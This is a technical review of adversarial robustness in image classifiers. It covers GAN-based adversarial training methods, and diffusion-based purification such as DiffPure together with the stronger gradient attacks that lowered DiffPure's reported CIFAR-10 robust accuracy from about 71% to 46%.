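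*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) addresses both problems by allowing a separate generator for each class and counting an answer as wrong only if it differs from the true label. The inequality now expands the set of codes that the classifier already gets wrong, instead of the boundary between classes. For an $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$ equal to the generators' local Lipschitz constant, a classifier with 5% test error in every class can have at most about 74% robust accuracy. With 1% test error the limit rises to 91%, and a perfect classifier has no limit. This agrees with the link that Stutz and colleagues found between test error and on-manifold robustness. On MNIST and ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that existing robust classifiers were far below their theoretical limits.

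### The standard CIFAR-10 budget

Neither theorem shows that robustness at the standard budget of 8/255 is impossible. The CIFAR-10 estimate by Fawzi and colleagues guarantees that, for a quarter of images, a perturbation of at most a tenth of the average image's length will succeed. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a typical value of 0.5, an image has length $0.5 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 27.7$, so a tenth is about 2.8. The longest perturbation within 8/255 is shorter, at 1.74. This comparison is rough because Fawzi and colleagues do not state the pixel scale they used.

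A shorter $\ell_2$ perturbation would not establish a limit at 8/255 either, because it can still change a single pixel value by far more than 8 levels. To derive such a limit from the theorem, one would have to measure how much the generator can change any single pixel value and show that the generator models real photographs accurately at that scale.

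## Training classifiers in a game against a generator

GAN training and adversarial training both train a network to classify images while an opponent supplies difficult ones. Researchers have combined the two in several ways, hoping that a generator would make the classifier more robust. The most credible gain is from Rob-GAN, which improved on ordinary adversarial training by up to about 7 percentage points. Other papers report larger gains, but measured them using attacks that may have been too weak.

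### Two min-max games

Adversarial training has the form $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[\max_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big]$, with $\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon$. From the discriminator's side, GAN training looks similar:

$$\min_D \max_G \; \Big\{ -\mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))] \Big\}.$$

This is the usual GAN loss with its sign and the order of the two players reversed. The order can matter in theory, but in practice training alternates between the two networks.

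The opponent in adversarial training has no weights of its own. It runs a new search each time, starting from a real image and staying within a distance limit that should keep the true label unchanged. A GAN's generator is a network that produces whole images from random codes, with no distance limit. If the generator is perfect, the discriminator can do no better than output 1/2 for every image, whereas adversarial training is useful only if the classifier can still tell the classes apart.

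### A network that supplies the perturbations

Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, kept the bounded-perturbation game but replaced the search with a network. Their generator $G$ receives the gradient $\Delta = \nabla_x F_y(x)$, where $F_y(x)$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class, and outputs a perturbation. It minimises

$$F_y\big(x + G(\Delta)\big) + c\,\|G(\Delta)\|_2^2,$$

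while the classifier minimises the average of its cross-entropy losses on $x$ and on $x + G(\Delta)$. The two networks take one step each in turn. There is no latent code and no discriminator, so the method resembles a GAN only in its alternating updates. It also has no fixed budget. If $c$ is too low, the generator makes huge perturbations, and if $c$ is too high, it makes none.

The method's best result is on clean images. Lee and colleagues deliberately used a small network and repeated each experiment 50 times:

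| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-100, clean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.48% | 44.32% |
| Dropout | 78.49% | 46.29% |
| One-step attack, $\ell_\infty$ | 78.12% | 45.16% |
| Generative Adversarial Trainer | 80.33% | 50.44% |

CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Lee and colleagues suggest that the generator helps because it can adjust the size of the perturbation to each image, while the one-step attack uses the same size for every image.

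The evidence for robustness is much weaker. Lee and colleagues attacked their classifiers only with a single gradient step, and Mądry and colleagues showed soon afterwards that a network can resist such attacks and still fail completely against PGD. The training settings are also odd, because Lee and colleagues reason that the generator stays close to its optimum if the classifier changes slowly, yet they gave the classifier a learning rate 1,000 times higher than the generator's. Training took three to four times as long as training with the one-step attack.

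Later researchers kept trying to use a network in the inner loop, partly because multi-step gradient attacks tend to lack diversity, as *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) notes. But a more elaborate game does not necessarily make the classifier more robust. *GanDef* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2019) used a GAN-style competition to influence which features the classifier learns, and reported about the same accuracy on white-box adversarial examples as existing adversarial training.

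### Rob-GAN

*Rob-GAN* begins with a weakness of adversarial training. An adversarially trained VGG16 network was far more accurate under attack on its CIFAR-10 training images than on test images. The slope of its loss with respect to the pixels stayed low around training images but kept growing around test images. More training data should narrow this gap, and a generator can supply an unlimited amount. In its simplest form, the proposal is to minimise

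$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \max_{\|\delta_i\| \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim p_g} \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y),$$

where the first term covers the $N$ real training images and the second covers images from the generator.

Rob-GAN trains the generator and the classifier together. Its discriminator has two outputs, like that of an AC-GAN: one judges whether an image is real, and the other predicts its class. Training works as follows:

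1. Run PGD on a batch of real images to raise the discriminator's loss.
2. Have the generator draw images of chosen classes.
3. Update the discriminator to separate the attacked real images from the generated ones, and to classify the attacked real images correctly.
4. Update the generator so that its images pass as real and the discriminator assigns them to the intended classes.
5. When this joint training ends, fine-tune the class output alone on attacked real images and attacked generated images.

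A standard AC-GAN trains the discriminator to classify generated images as well as real ones. Rob-GAN drops the loss term for classifying generated images from joint training, because early generated images are bad and classifying them gives the discriminator uninformative gradients. The classifier learns from labelled generated images only during fine-tuning, which improved its accuracy considerably.

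The experiments used CIFAR-10 and 143 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.08 is probably equal to about 10 levels out of 255. The table converts the budgets on that assumption:

| Dataset | PGD budget (levels out of 255) | Adversarial training | Rob-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 81.45% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6 | 69.15% | 70.41% |
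| CIFAR-10 | 5.1 | 53.74% | 57.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.2 | 23.58% | 30.25% |
| ImageNet subset | 0 | 20.05% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet subset | 1.3 | 18.3% | 25.2% |
| ImageNet subset | 2.6 | 12.52% | 19.1% |
| ImageNet subset | 3.8 | 8.32% | 13.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the two classifiers are about equally accurate on clean images, but Rob-GAN's advantage grows with the attack budget to 6.7 points, which looks like a real gain in robustness. On the ImageNet subset, most of the improvement seems to come from Rob-GAN's classifier being more accurate overall, since at the largest budget adversarial training kept 41% of its clean accuracy and Rob-GAN kept 42%.

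These numbers come from PGD alone, and the paper does not give the number of steps. AutoAttack would probably lower the results in both columns. The comparison is still more trustworthy than those for projection defences, because Rob-GAN uses the generator only during training. The finished classifier is an ordinary network with no cleaning step, search or randomness to disrupt the gradients, and it has the same architecture as the adversarially trained network it is compared with.

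The attacks also improved the generator. On the ImageNet subset, a GAN with spectral normalisation had Inception scores (higher is better) of 11.5 at 64 pixels and 28.2 at 128 pixels. Rob-GAN passed these scores within 25 and 50 epochs, respectively. With the same loss, adding PGD to the discriminator's training gave faster progress and a better final score.

*Rob-GAN* explains the faster progress through the discriminator's slope. Suppose the discriminator currently recognises every generated image as artificial, with an output near 0. To raise that output to 1 in a single update, the generator's weights $w$ must move far enough that

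$$1 \;\lesssim\; L_D\, L_G\, \|w_{t+1} - w_t\|,$$

where $L_D$ and $L_G$ measure how quickly the outputs of the two networks can change. If $L_D$ is 100 and $L_G$ is 1, a move of 0.01 may be enough, so the generator can fool the discriminator without drawing better images. With an $L_D$ of 1, it needs a move of at least 1. The bound does not show that a larger move leads to better images, so the Inception scores are better evidence than the derivation.

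### ATGAN and its checks for obfuscated gradients

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Global Adversarial Robustness Generalization With Adversarially Trained GAN*, returned to cleaning the input. Their ATGAN has a generator that takes an attacked image and outputs a cleaned one, as in APE-GAN, followed by a discriminator that also predicts the class. APE-GAN had trained on attacks against the classifier alone, so an attacker who also differentiated through the cleaning network broke it easily. ATGAN runs PGD through both networks at every training step:

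$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L\big(D_c(G(x+\delta)),\, y\big),$$

where $D_c$ is the discriminator's class output. Both networks then learn from the resulting images. The generator also minimises a perceptual loss, which compares its output with the clean image using the first-layer features of another trained network.

Wang and colleagues ran two tests for obfuscated gradients. They increased the number of PGD steps to 1,000, and they removed the perturbation limit, which should let a working attack succeed on every image:

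| Dataset | Budget | PGD, 7 or 40 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | No limit, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 68.0% | 64.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 58.8% | 56.0% | 0.7% |

ATGAN passes both tests, unlike Defense-GAN. But a defence can pass them and still have poor gradients within the budget, and other results suggest that the attacks were weak. On MNIST, an ordinary convolutional network trained at a budget of 0.3 had 85.7% accuracy at 0.15 and 99.9% at 0.30. True robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so the attack at 0.30 must have missed adversarial examples that the attack at 0.15 found.

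A likely cause is the step size, which Wang and colleagues give as 1 for MNIST. If that is on the same scale as the budgets, each step overshoots the budget, and clipping sets the change in nearly every pixel to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. PGD then tests almost no values in between, and a network can learn to handle changes of exactly the size it trained on. This would explain why the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 5.0% at a budget of 0.45. It would also make the 1,000-step test on MNIST uninformative, since extra steps would only jump between the same extremes.

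The CIFAR-10 results have a similar problem. A ResNet18 trained at a budget of only 2/255 supposedly kept 54.4% accuracy at 14/255, while the much larger network of Mądry and colleagues, trained at 8/255, had kept 50.0% at 8/255. Even on these tests, ATGAN's advantage was inconsistent. It beat ResNet18 at every test budget when both were trained at 2/255, but lost at every one when both were trained at 8/255, the standard budget.

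### Training on pairs of latent codes

Jalal and colleagues used a generator to find images that an adversarially trained classifier still labeled inconsistently. Their overpowered attack, which also helped break Defense-GAN, searches for two latent codes whose images are close together but get different labels. The classifier is then trained to classify both images the same way. The search covers far fewer dimensions than a search over pixels, and it can reach images that are not near any training image.

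On MNIST, with a VAE as the generator, they proceeded as follows:

1. Train a classifier with ordinary adversarial training against 40-step PGD, at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5.
2. Find 50 pairs of codes and take a single gradient step to reduce the classifier's disagreement on them, with that loss multiplied by 0.01.
3. Resume ordinary adversarial training for five epochs.
4. Repeat the last two steps about ten times, and choose the final classifier by its robust accuracy on separate validation images.

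They compared the result with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against the stability of the classifier's answers:

| PGD attack | Adversarial training | TRADES | With latent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2 = 1.5$, 40 steps | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| $\ell_2 = 1.5$, 100 steps | 89.87% | 91.82% | 96.25% |
| $\ell_2 = 2.5$, 40 steps | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |
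| $\ell_2 = 2.5$, 100 steps | 75.90% | 68.86% | 95.16% |

The attacks all start from real test images, so the generator's quality doesn't affect the test itself. But the last column is suspiciously flat. When the budget rises from 1.5 to 2.5, well beyond the training budget, the new classifier loses about 1 point, while adversarial training loses 14 and TRADES loses 22. Athalye and colleagues list an attack that barely benefits from a larger budget as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients.

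The small difference between 40 and 100 steps does not show that the measured accuracy is close to the true robust accuracy, because extra steps cannot help an attack that has no useful gradient. If the new training made the classifier extremely confident, for example, the cross-entropy gradient could vanish, as Croce and Hein found for other defences. The relevant tests would be an attack using a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, many random restarts, a black-box attack, and PGD with no limit on the perturbation size. Without them, 96.26% and 95.21% are upper bounds, and the true robust accuracy could be far lower.

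It is also unclear why the training worked, if it did. The classifier saw only about 500 latent pairs, each with a very small weight. Jalal and colleagues suggest that the pairs push the classifier out of a local minimum, so that further adversarial training finds a better one. In that case, a random change to the weights might work as well. They report that ordinary adversarial training stopped improving performance on test images after 10 to 20 epochs, but not whether another kind of change would have restarted the improvement.

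Jalal and colleagues found that training on too many latent pairs could make the classifier overfit to artefacts of the generator, sometimes until it performed no better than chance. On CelebA, training against the latent attack left clean accuracy at 97% and reduced the share of valid pairs with conflicting labels from 57% to 22%. This reduction shows that the classifier became more consistent on the generator's images, but it does not measure robustness to small perturbations of real photographs.

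### One detector for each class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, built a generative model without a generator network. They later renamed the method Generative Adversarial Training, which is easy to confuse with the Generative Adversarial Trainer of Lee and colleagues. For each class $k$, they train a detector $h_k$ to accept clean images of that class and to reject images of other classes that PGD has altered to look like class $k$:

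$$\min_{h_k} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \notin k}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} L\big(h_k(x+\delta),\, 0\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in k}\Big[L\big(h_k(x),\, 1\big)\Big].$$

The training is asymmetrical because PGD attacks only the images from other classes. A detector for cats, for example, is trained on clean images of cats and altered images of dogs. PGD therefore acts as a GAN's generator, turning dogs into fake cats, and the detector acts as the discriminator. With no perturbation limit, the fakes could in theory match the real cats exactly, and the detector would then learn nothing. The limit keeps the fakes imperfect, which lets the detector retain information about where real cat images lie in image space.

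Yin and colleagues used the detectors in two ways. In the integrated system, an ordinary classifier predicts a class and that class's detector accepts or rejects the image. The generative system uses only the detectors. It assigns the image to the class whose detector gives the highest score, or rejects the image if that score is too low.

They tested the integrated system against adaptive attacks. An existing combined loss tended to get stuck while the detectors were still rejecting the image, so they used a simpler attack that first changes the classifier's answer and then tries to get past the detectors. On CIFAR-10, increasing PGD from 20 to 500 steps only reduced the probability that the first detector scored a random clean image of its class above a random attacked image from 0.922 to 0.920.

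Yin and colleagues also measured the average $\ell_2$ change at which every attacked image got past a detector that accepted 95% of clean images. This was 5.65 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.68 and 1.1 for the best earlier detectors. A poor attack inflates such distances because it makes larger changes than necessary, so these figures are best read as upper bounds on the defence's robustness. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues included this defence among the targets of their adaptive attacks. Yin and colleagues promise a "performance guarantee" in their abstract, but their evidence comes from PGD, which cannot prove that no attack exists.

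The training takes a lot of compute, since every class needs its own detector, and it can be sensitive to hyperparameters. For example, the PGD step size that Mądry and colleagues used to train their CIFAR-10 classifier did not produce robust detectors.

### Drawing images with a robust classifier

Adversarial training can also give a classifier some ability to generate images without a separate generator. Santurkar and colleagues demonstrated this in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). Their method draws noise from a Gaussian distribution fitted to one class, then runs PGD to raise the classifier's score for that class. Yin and colleagues repeated it with the same 60 steps of length 0.5 and the same $\ell_2$ distance limit of 30. A typical CIFAR-10 image has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 28, so the search may replace the starting noise completely.

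The same search on an ordinary classifier mostly produces noise, because tiny changes spread over many pixels are enough to raise the score. A linear classifier shows how adversarial training discourages this. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the score be $w^\top x$. The worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation lowers the margin to

$$y\,w^\top x - \varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

Suppose one pixel differs from mid-grey by 0.5 in the direction of the label, and another by 0.02. A weight of 1 on the first pixel adds 0.5 to the average margin, and the same weight on the second adds 0.02. With a perturbation budget of $8/255 \approx 0.031$, an attack can subtract 0.031 from the margin through either pixel. Ordinary training would keep both weights, but adversarial training keeps the first and removes the second. The gradient of the score then involves only pixels where the classes visibly differ, and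 changing an image along that gradient draws those differences.

This explanation doesn't require a model of how probable an image is. Yin and colleagues explain their detectors differently, based on the resemblance to GAN training. In their account, if the fakes approach the real images of a class, the detector has to learn what that class looks like. Joint energy-based models explicitly connect classifiers to generative models by using a classifier's logits to define a probability for images.

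Yin and colleagues compared the two kinds of training using images generated from the same noise. Their detectors produced images with clear content, while the adversarially trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues gave high scores to some images that were hard to recognise. A classifier trained only on attacked versions of real photographs always assigns an image to one of ten classes, and its loss does not train it to reject unrecognisable images.

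Despite the clearer images, the detectors were not much more robust than the adversarially trained classifier at the usual budgets. On CIFAR-10, the two systems made similar numbers of errors on attacked images, although attacks on the detectors had to add more visible features of the wrong class. On MNIST, both systems had trained on a budget of 0.3. At 0.4, the detectors were more robust than the classifier, whose error rose to 94.1%.

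These experiments show that training against attacks can produce a usable image model, but not that learning to generate images makes a classifier robust, since every robust network in them also saw PGD images during training. Separating the two effects requires a network trained with the generative loss but without the attacks. Wang and colleagues trained such a version of ATGAN, and it kept much more accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 than an ordinary ResNet18. But they report that standard GAN training leaves obfuscated gradients in the generator, so PGD may have failed to find the adversarial examples.

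## Cleaning images with a diffusion model

Diffusion purification adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and classifies the result. Unlike Defense-GAN, it does not force the image into a generator's narrow range. The diffusion model can be trained on clean images alone. In 2022 the method seemed to beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with about 71% accuracy under attack at the standard budget of 8/255. Stronger attacks have since cut that to about 46%, which is well below adversarial training but far above the 9% that PixelDefend kept at the same budget.

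### Energy-based purification

The idea grew out of earlier defences that used energy-based models. A defender can clean an image by moving it towards lower energy $E_\theta(x)$, where images are more probable. The usual method is Langevin dynamics, which adds a little noise $z_k$ at every step:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\tau}{2}\nabla E_\theta(x_k) + \sqrt{\tau}\,z_k.$$

Hill and colleagues purified CIFAR-10 images this way. Yoon and colleagues replaced the energy gradient with a score network, added Gaussian noise to the input only at the start, and then took at most eight steps. Their defence, ADP, is close to diffusion purification.

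Both methods did fairly well against BPDA combined with EOT. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) lists robust accuracies of 54.90% for Hill's method and 70.01% for ADP. But eight steps are few enough for an attacker to differentiate through directly. Lee and Kim (2023) did so in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, and ADP's accuracy fell to 33.48%, compared with 66.91% in their own BPDA test.

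### The DiffPure procedure

Nie and colleagues call their method DiffPure. It takes a trained diffusion model and an ordinary classifier, changes neither, and handles each input $x_a$ in three steps:

1. Choose a time $t^*$ between 0 and 1 and add the corresponding amount of noise in one go:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon, \qquad \alpha(t) = \exp\Big(-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds\Big).$$

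2. Run the reverse process from $t^*$ back to 0 in small steps of size $h$:

$$x(t-h) = x(t) + \tfrac12\beta(t)\big[x(t) + 2\,s_\theta(x(t),t)\big]h + \sqrt{\beta(t)\,h}\;z.$$

3. Classify the result, $\hat x(0)$.

Here $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which the forward process adds noise, $s_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the score, and $\epsilon$ and $z$ are standard Gaussian noise, with a new $z$ drawn at every step. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses $t^* = 0.1$ and $h = 0.001$, so it runs the network 100 times per image. Nie and colleagues concede that this is too slow for real-time use.

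### Whether the noise hides the attack

Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noising to time $t$, and $q_t$ the same for attacked images. To argue for DiffPure, Nie and colleagues first prove that the KL divergence between $p_t$ and $q_t$ can only fall as $t$ grows, and infer that the noise removes the attack. The theorem does not establish how much the divergence falls, and it would hold even with too little noise to remove the attack.

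Lee and Kim describe a noise schedule that corresponds to $\beta$ rising linearly from 0.1 to 20. The integral of $\beta$ up to $t^* = 0.1$ is 0.1095, which gives $\alpha = 0.896$ and noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.104} \approx 0.32$. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for diffusion models, a perturbation of 8/255 becomes 0.063. The standard deviation of the noise is therefore about five times the size of the perturbation at each pixel.

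That sounds like enough to bury it. But the perturbation covers 3,072 values at once, and its total effect adds up while independent noise partly cancels. For a perturbation $\delta$ that uses the full budget everywhere, the noisy clean image and the noisy attacked image have Gaussian distributions with the same spread and different centres, and the KL divergence between them is

$$\frac{\alpha\,\|\delta\|_2^2}{2(1-\alpha)} = \frac{0.896 \times 12.1}{2 \times 0.104} \approx 52 \text{ nats}.$$

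An observer who knew the clean image and the perturbation could look at one noisy picture and say whether it contained the attack, with about one error in six million. More noise helps only slowly:

| $t^*$ | Contrast kept | Noise (standard deviation) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99% | 0.17 | 199 nats |
| 0.075 | 97% | 0.25 | 92 nats |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.32 | 52 nats |
| 0.15 | 89% | 0.46 | 22 nats |
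| 0.3 | 63% | 0.78 | 4 nats |

The divergence stays above 1 nat until $t^*$ is about 0.44, when the image has only 37% of its contrast left.

This calculation compares one image with its attacked version, whereas the theorem compares whole populations of images, whose divergence is at most the average over such pairs and may be far smaller. The denoiser also doesn't know the clean image, so it can't use all the information that the ideal observer could. The 52 nats still rule out the simplest explanation, that the noise destroys the attack. Most of the information about a full-budget perturbation remains in the noisy image, so any protection DiffPure gives must come from how the denoiser processes that image.

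A second theorem bounds how far the purified image can end up from the clean one. With $\gamma = \tfrac12\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds$ and a score no longer than $C_s/2$,

$$\|\hat x(0) - x\| \leq \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C + \gamma\,C_s,$$

with high probability, where $C$ depends on the number of pixels and on the chosen probability. The last two terms grow with $t^*$, so the theorem supports keeping $t^*$ small. But the first term is the whole length of the perturbation, with no reduction at all. At $t^* = 0.1$ and 95% probability, the second term is about 27.5, eight times the length of the perturbation. A bound this loose cannot show that purification removes anything.

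### Choosing the noise level

In practice the defender picks $t^*$ by experiment. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much destroys the details that identify the object. Clean accuracy therefore falls steadily as $t^*$ grows, while robust accuracy usually rises and then falls. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, measured this on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and an attack budget of 4/255:

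| $t^*$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71.88% | 12.46% |
| 0.1 | 68.75% | 24.62% |
| 0.15 | 67.79% | 28.13% |
| 0.2 | 65.62% | 26.83% |

The $t^*$ that gives the highest robust accuracy depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim found that robust accuracy peaked near $t^* = 0.2$, twice the value that Nie and colleagues had chosen. A defender who tunes $t^*$ against a weak attack is likely to add too little noise.

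### The first results

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure with a Wide ResNet classifier (WRN-28-10) had 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of that size in their comparison had 65.24% robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 had 40.93% robust accuracy, compared with 37.89% for adversarial training.

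"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" also compares diffusion with other generative models as purifiers. The task was to detect glasses in photographs of celebrity faces, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Under BPDA and EOT, accuracy was 0% with a VAE, 10.80% with a GAN that searches for the latent code, 75.00% with a GAN that uses an encoder, and 90.63% with DiffPure. On the harder task of detecting smiles, DiffPure's accuracy dropped to 59.12%, still the highest of the group.

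Nie and colleagues evaluated DiffPure carefully by the standards of the time. They ran both standard AutoAttack and its version for randomised defences, and reported the lower result. They also ran two checks for obfuscated gradients. DiffPure kept 85.42% accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and 89.58% on adversarial examples built against the classifier alone, no lower than on clean images. Both attacks did worse than the white-box attack, as they should on a defence with usable gradients. But Athalye and colleagues had warned that a defence can pass such checks and still have unusable gradients, and this turned out to be true of DiffPure.

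### Obstacles for the attacker

Every operation in DiffPure is differentiable, so in principle PGD can run through the whole system. The first difficulty is memory, because ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every network call, and DiffPure makes 100 calls. With 16 CIFAR-10 images, Kang and colleagues measured about 14 gigabytes for 5 denoising steps and 39 gigabytes for 20. Thirty steps did not fit on their 49-gigabyte graphics card.

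Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method. It starts from the purified image and solves a second stochastic equation that retraces the path towards $x(t^*)$, computing the gradient along the way. Nothing has to be stored, but the retraced path and the gradient are only as accurate as the numerical solver. They checked the method on one-dimensional Gaussian data, where they knew the exact gradient, and found that the error shrank with the step size, but a deep network in 3,072 dimensions is a much harder case.

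Lee and Kim's cleanest test of the adjoint method used a deterministic reverse process, called the probability flow ODE, with a step size of 0.01. This takes only ten steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. Accuracy under the same attack was 70.47% with adjoint gradients and 35.96% with exact ones. Adjoint gradients are not always this poor, since Nie and colleagues had used them with AutoAttack to reduce the accuracy of a version of DiffPure with this kind of reverse process to 39.86%.

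A gradient chain as long as DiffPure's can also vanish or explode, as happened with PixelDefend. The random draws change the gradient on every run, so the attacker needs EOT, which multiplies the computation. An attack with 200 iterations and 20 draws per iteration needs 4,000 gradients per image. For 512 images and 100 denoising steps, that is about 205 million network calls, and the attacker must also differentiate each one. Lee and Kim estimate that even 30 network calls per gradient would take almost ten days on one A100 graphics card. All the main evaluations use only 512 test images because the attack needs so much computation.

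### From 71% to 46%

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they attacked a version of DiffPure with 20 steps instead of 100 and tested the resulting images on the original. The surrogate's exact gradients approximate those of DiffPure. With PGD and EOT, this attack reduced accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the same attack used adjoint gradients. The attack was weaker when the surrogate approximated DiffPure less closely, with accuracy at 50.12% for 10 steps and 62.93% for 4.

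The choice of attack mattered too. With surrogate gradients, PGD was stronger than AutoAttack, which left accuracy at 63.60%, almost 17 points higher. AutoAttack is the more reliable of the two on deterministic classifiers, but it uses measured losses to adjust its step size and choose its best image, and a lucky random draw can make both choices wrong.

Kang and colleagues' attack, DiffAttack, computes gradients through the full process. It stores the intermediate images on the forward pass, then works backwards one step at a time, recomputing the network's internal results for each step and discarding them after use. With 1,000 steps, it used less than 4 gigabytes of memory, but computing one gradient took 86 seconds. (The DiffAttack compared with ScoreAG in an earlier section is a different attack.)

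To help with vanishing gradients, DiffAttack also adds a second loss,

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\mathbb E_t\big[w(t)\,d(x_t, x'_t)\big],$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss, $x_t$ is the image at time $t$ while DiffPure adds noise, $x'_t$ is the image at the same noise level on the way back, $d$ is a distance and $w(t)$ is a weight. Maximising the second term makes the reverse process stray from the path it should follow, and it gives the attacker a signal at intermediate steps instead of only at the end. DiffAttack also keeps optimising images that the classifier already gets wrong, since a single error under random noise may be luck.

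Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, used a plainer method: PGD, exact gradients with the same store-and-recompute technique, and no extra loss. These are the four evaluations side by side, all on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 with 20 random draws per gradient:

| Evaluation | Gradients | Iterations | Result reported | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | AutoAttack defaults | Lower of two AutoAttack versions | 70.64% | 71.29% |
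| Lee and Kim | Exact for a 20-step surrogate | 200 | Mean of five runs | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| Kang and colleagues | Exact, plus the second loss | 100 | Mean of three seeds | 46.88% | 45.31% |
| Li and colleagues | Exact | 200 | Three runs | – | 45.83% |

Li and colleagues compare their result with 71.29% and 51.13%, both for the larger classifier, so theirs is probably for that classifier too. If so, their result is about 5 points lower than that of the best earlier attack in their comparison.

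Four of the five later figures are within 2 points of each other. With 512 images, the sampling error alone is about 2.2 points, so the table doesn't show which of the later attacks is strongest. It does suggest that exact gradients matter more than the second loss, since plain PGD did as well without it. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of draws and, separately, the number of iterations, accuracy stayed between 45.6% and 46.2%. This kind of attack seems to have reached its limit, although a different kind might do better.

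DiffPure's robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 no longer beats adversarial training. It also lost its lead on ImageNet, where DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy from 40.93% to 28.13%, about 10 points below the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the original comparison.

### Averages over random draws

A robust accuracy of 46% is less definite for DiffPure than for a deterministic classifier, because the same attacked image can be classified correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Averaging over runs counts such an image as a partial success.

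Two defences with the same accuracy under attack can differ greatly when the attacker can retry. Suppose one always classifies the same 46% of images correctly, while the other classifies every image correctly 46% of the time. If the attacker may submit each image ten times and needs only one error, the first defence still scores 46%, but the second scores $0.46^{10}$, or about 0.04%. Whether one error should count as a failure depends on the application. One error is enough to get a banned picture past an upload filter, but a system that purifies an image many times and takes a vote is harder to beat by luck.

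Lee and Kim tried such voting with 40 purification runs per image at $t^* = 0.2$. Clean accuracy rose by 8.17 points, and robust accuracy stayed about the same. If the classifier had been right on close to half the runs for every attacked image, voting should have changed robust accuracy considerably, so it was probably either consistently right or consistently wrong on most of them. This evidence is indirect, and counting the errors for each image would settle the question.

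### Why BPDA fails here

BPDA broke PixelDefend almost completely, and later researchers treated it as the strongest test of a purifier. Against diffusion models it is weak. Lee and Kim compared it with attacks that differentiate through the defence or a close surrogate:

| Defence | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
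| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

DISCO predicts a clean colour for each pixel with a separate network and does not use a diffusion model. Against DiffPure, BPDA is only slightly more effective than Square Attack, which uses no gradients and left accuracy between 82.8% and 85.4% in two tests.

BPDA assumes that the cleaning step has roughly the same derivative as the identity function. Purification returns an image that looks similar to its input, but its derivative may still be very different from the identity's. This is probably also why BPDA did badly against Defense-GAN.

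GDMP shows how misleading the result can be. It is a variant of DiffPure that purifies four times and pulls each result back towards the input, so as to preserve the content of the picture. Lee and Kim tested it with two kinds of pull, one based on mean squared error and one on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity:

| Pull towards the input | Clean | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
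| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Under BPDA, the pull raises clean accuracy by up to 6 points and barely changes robust accuracy. Under attacks with better gradients, the SSIM version loses nearly all its robustness because it also preserves the perturbation.

### Explanations of the remaining robustness

An undefended classifier has no accuracy left at this perturbation budget, so the 46% still needs an explanation. Researchers have proposed that the purifier removes the perturbation, that its randomness hinders the attacker, or that it compresses the space of inputs so that different images come out more alike.

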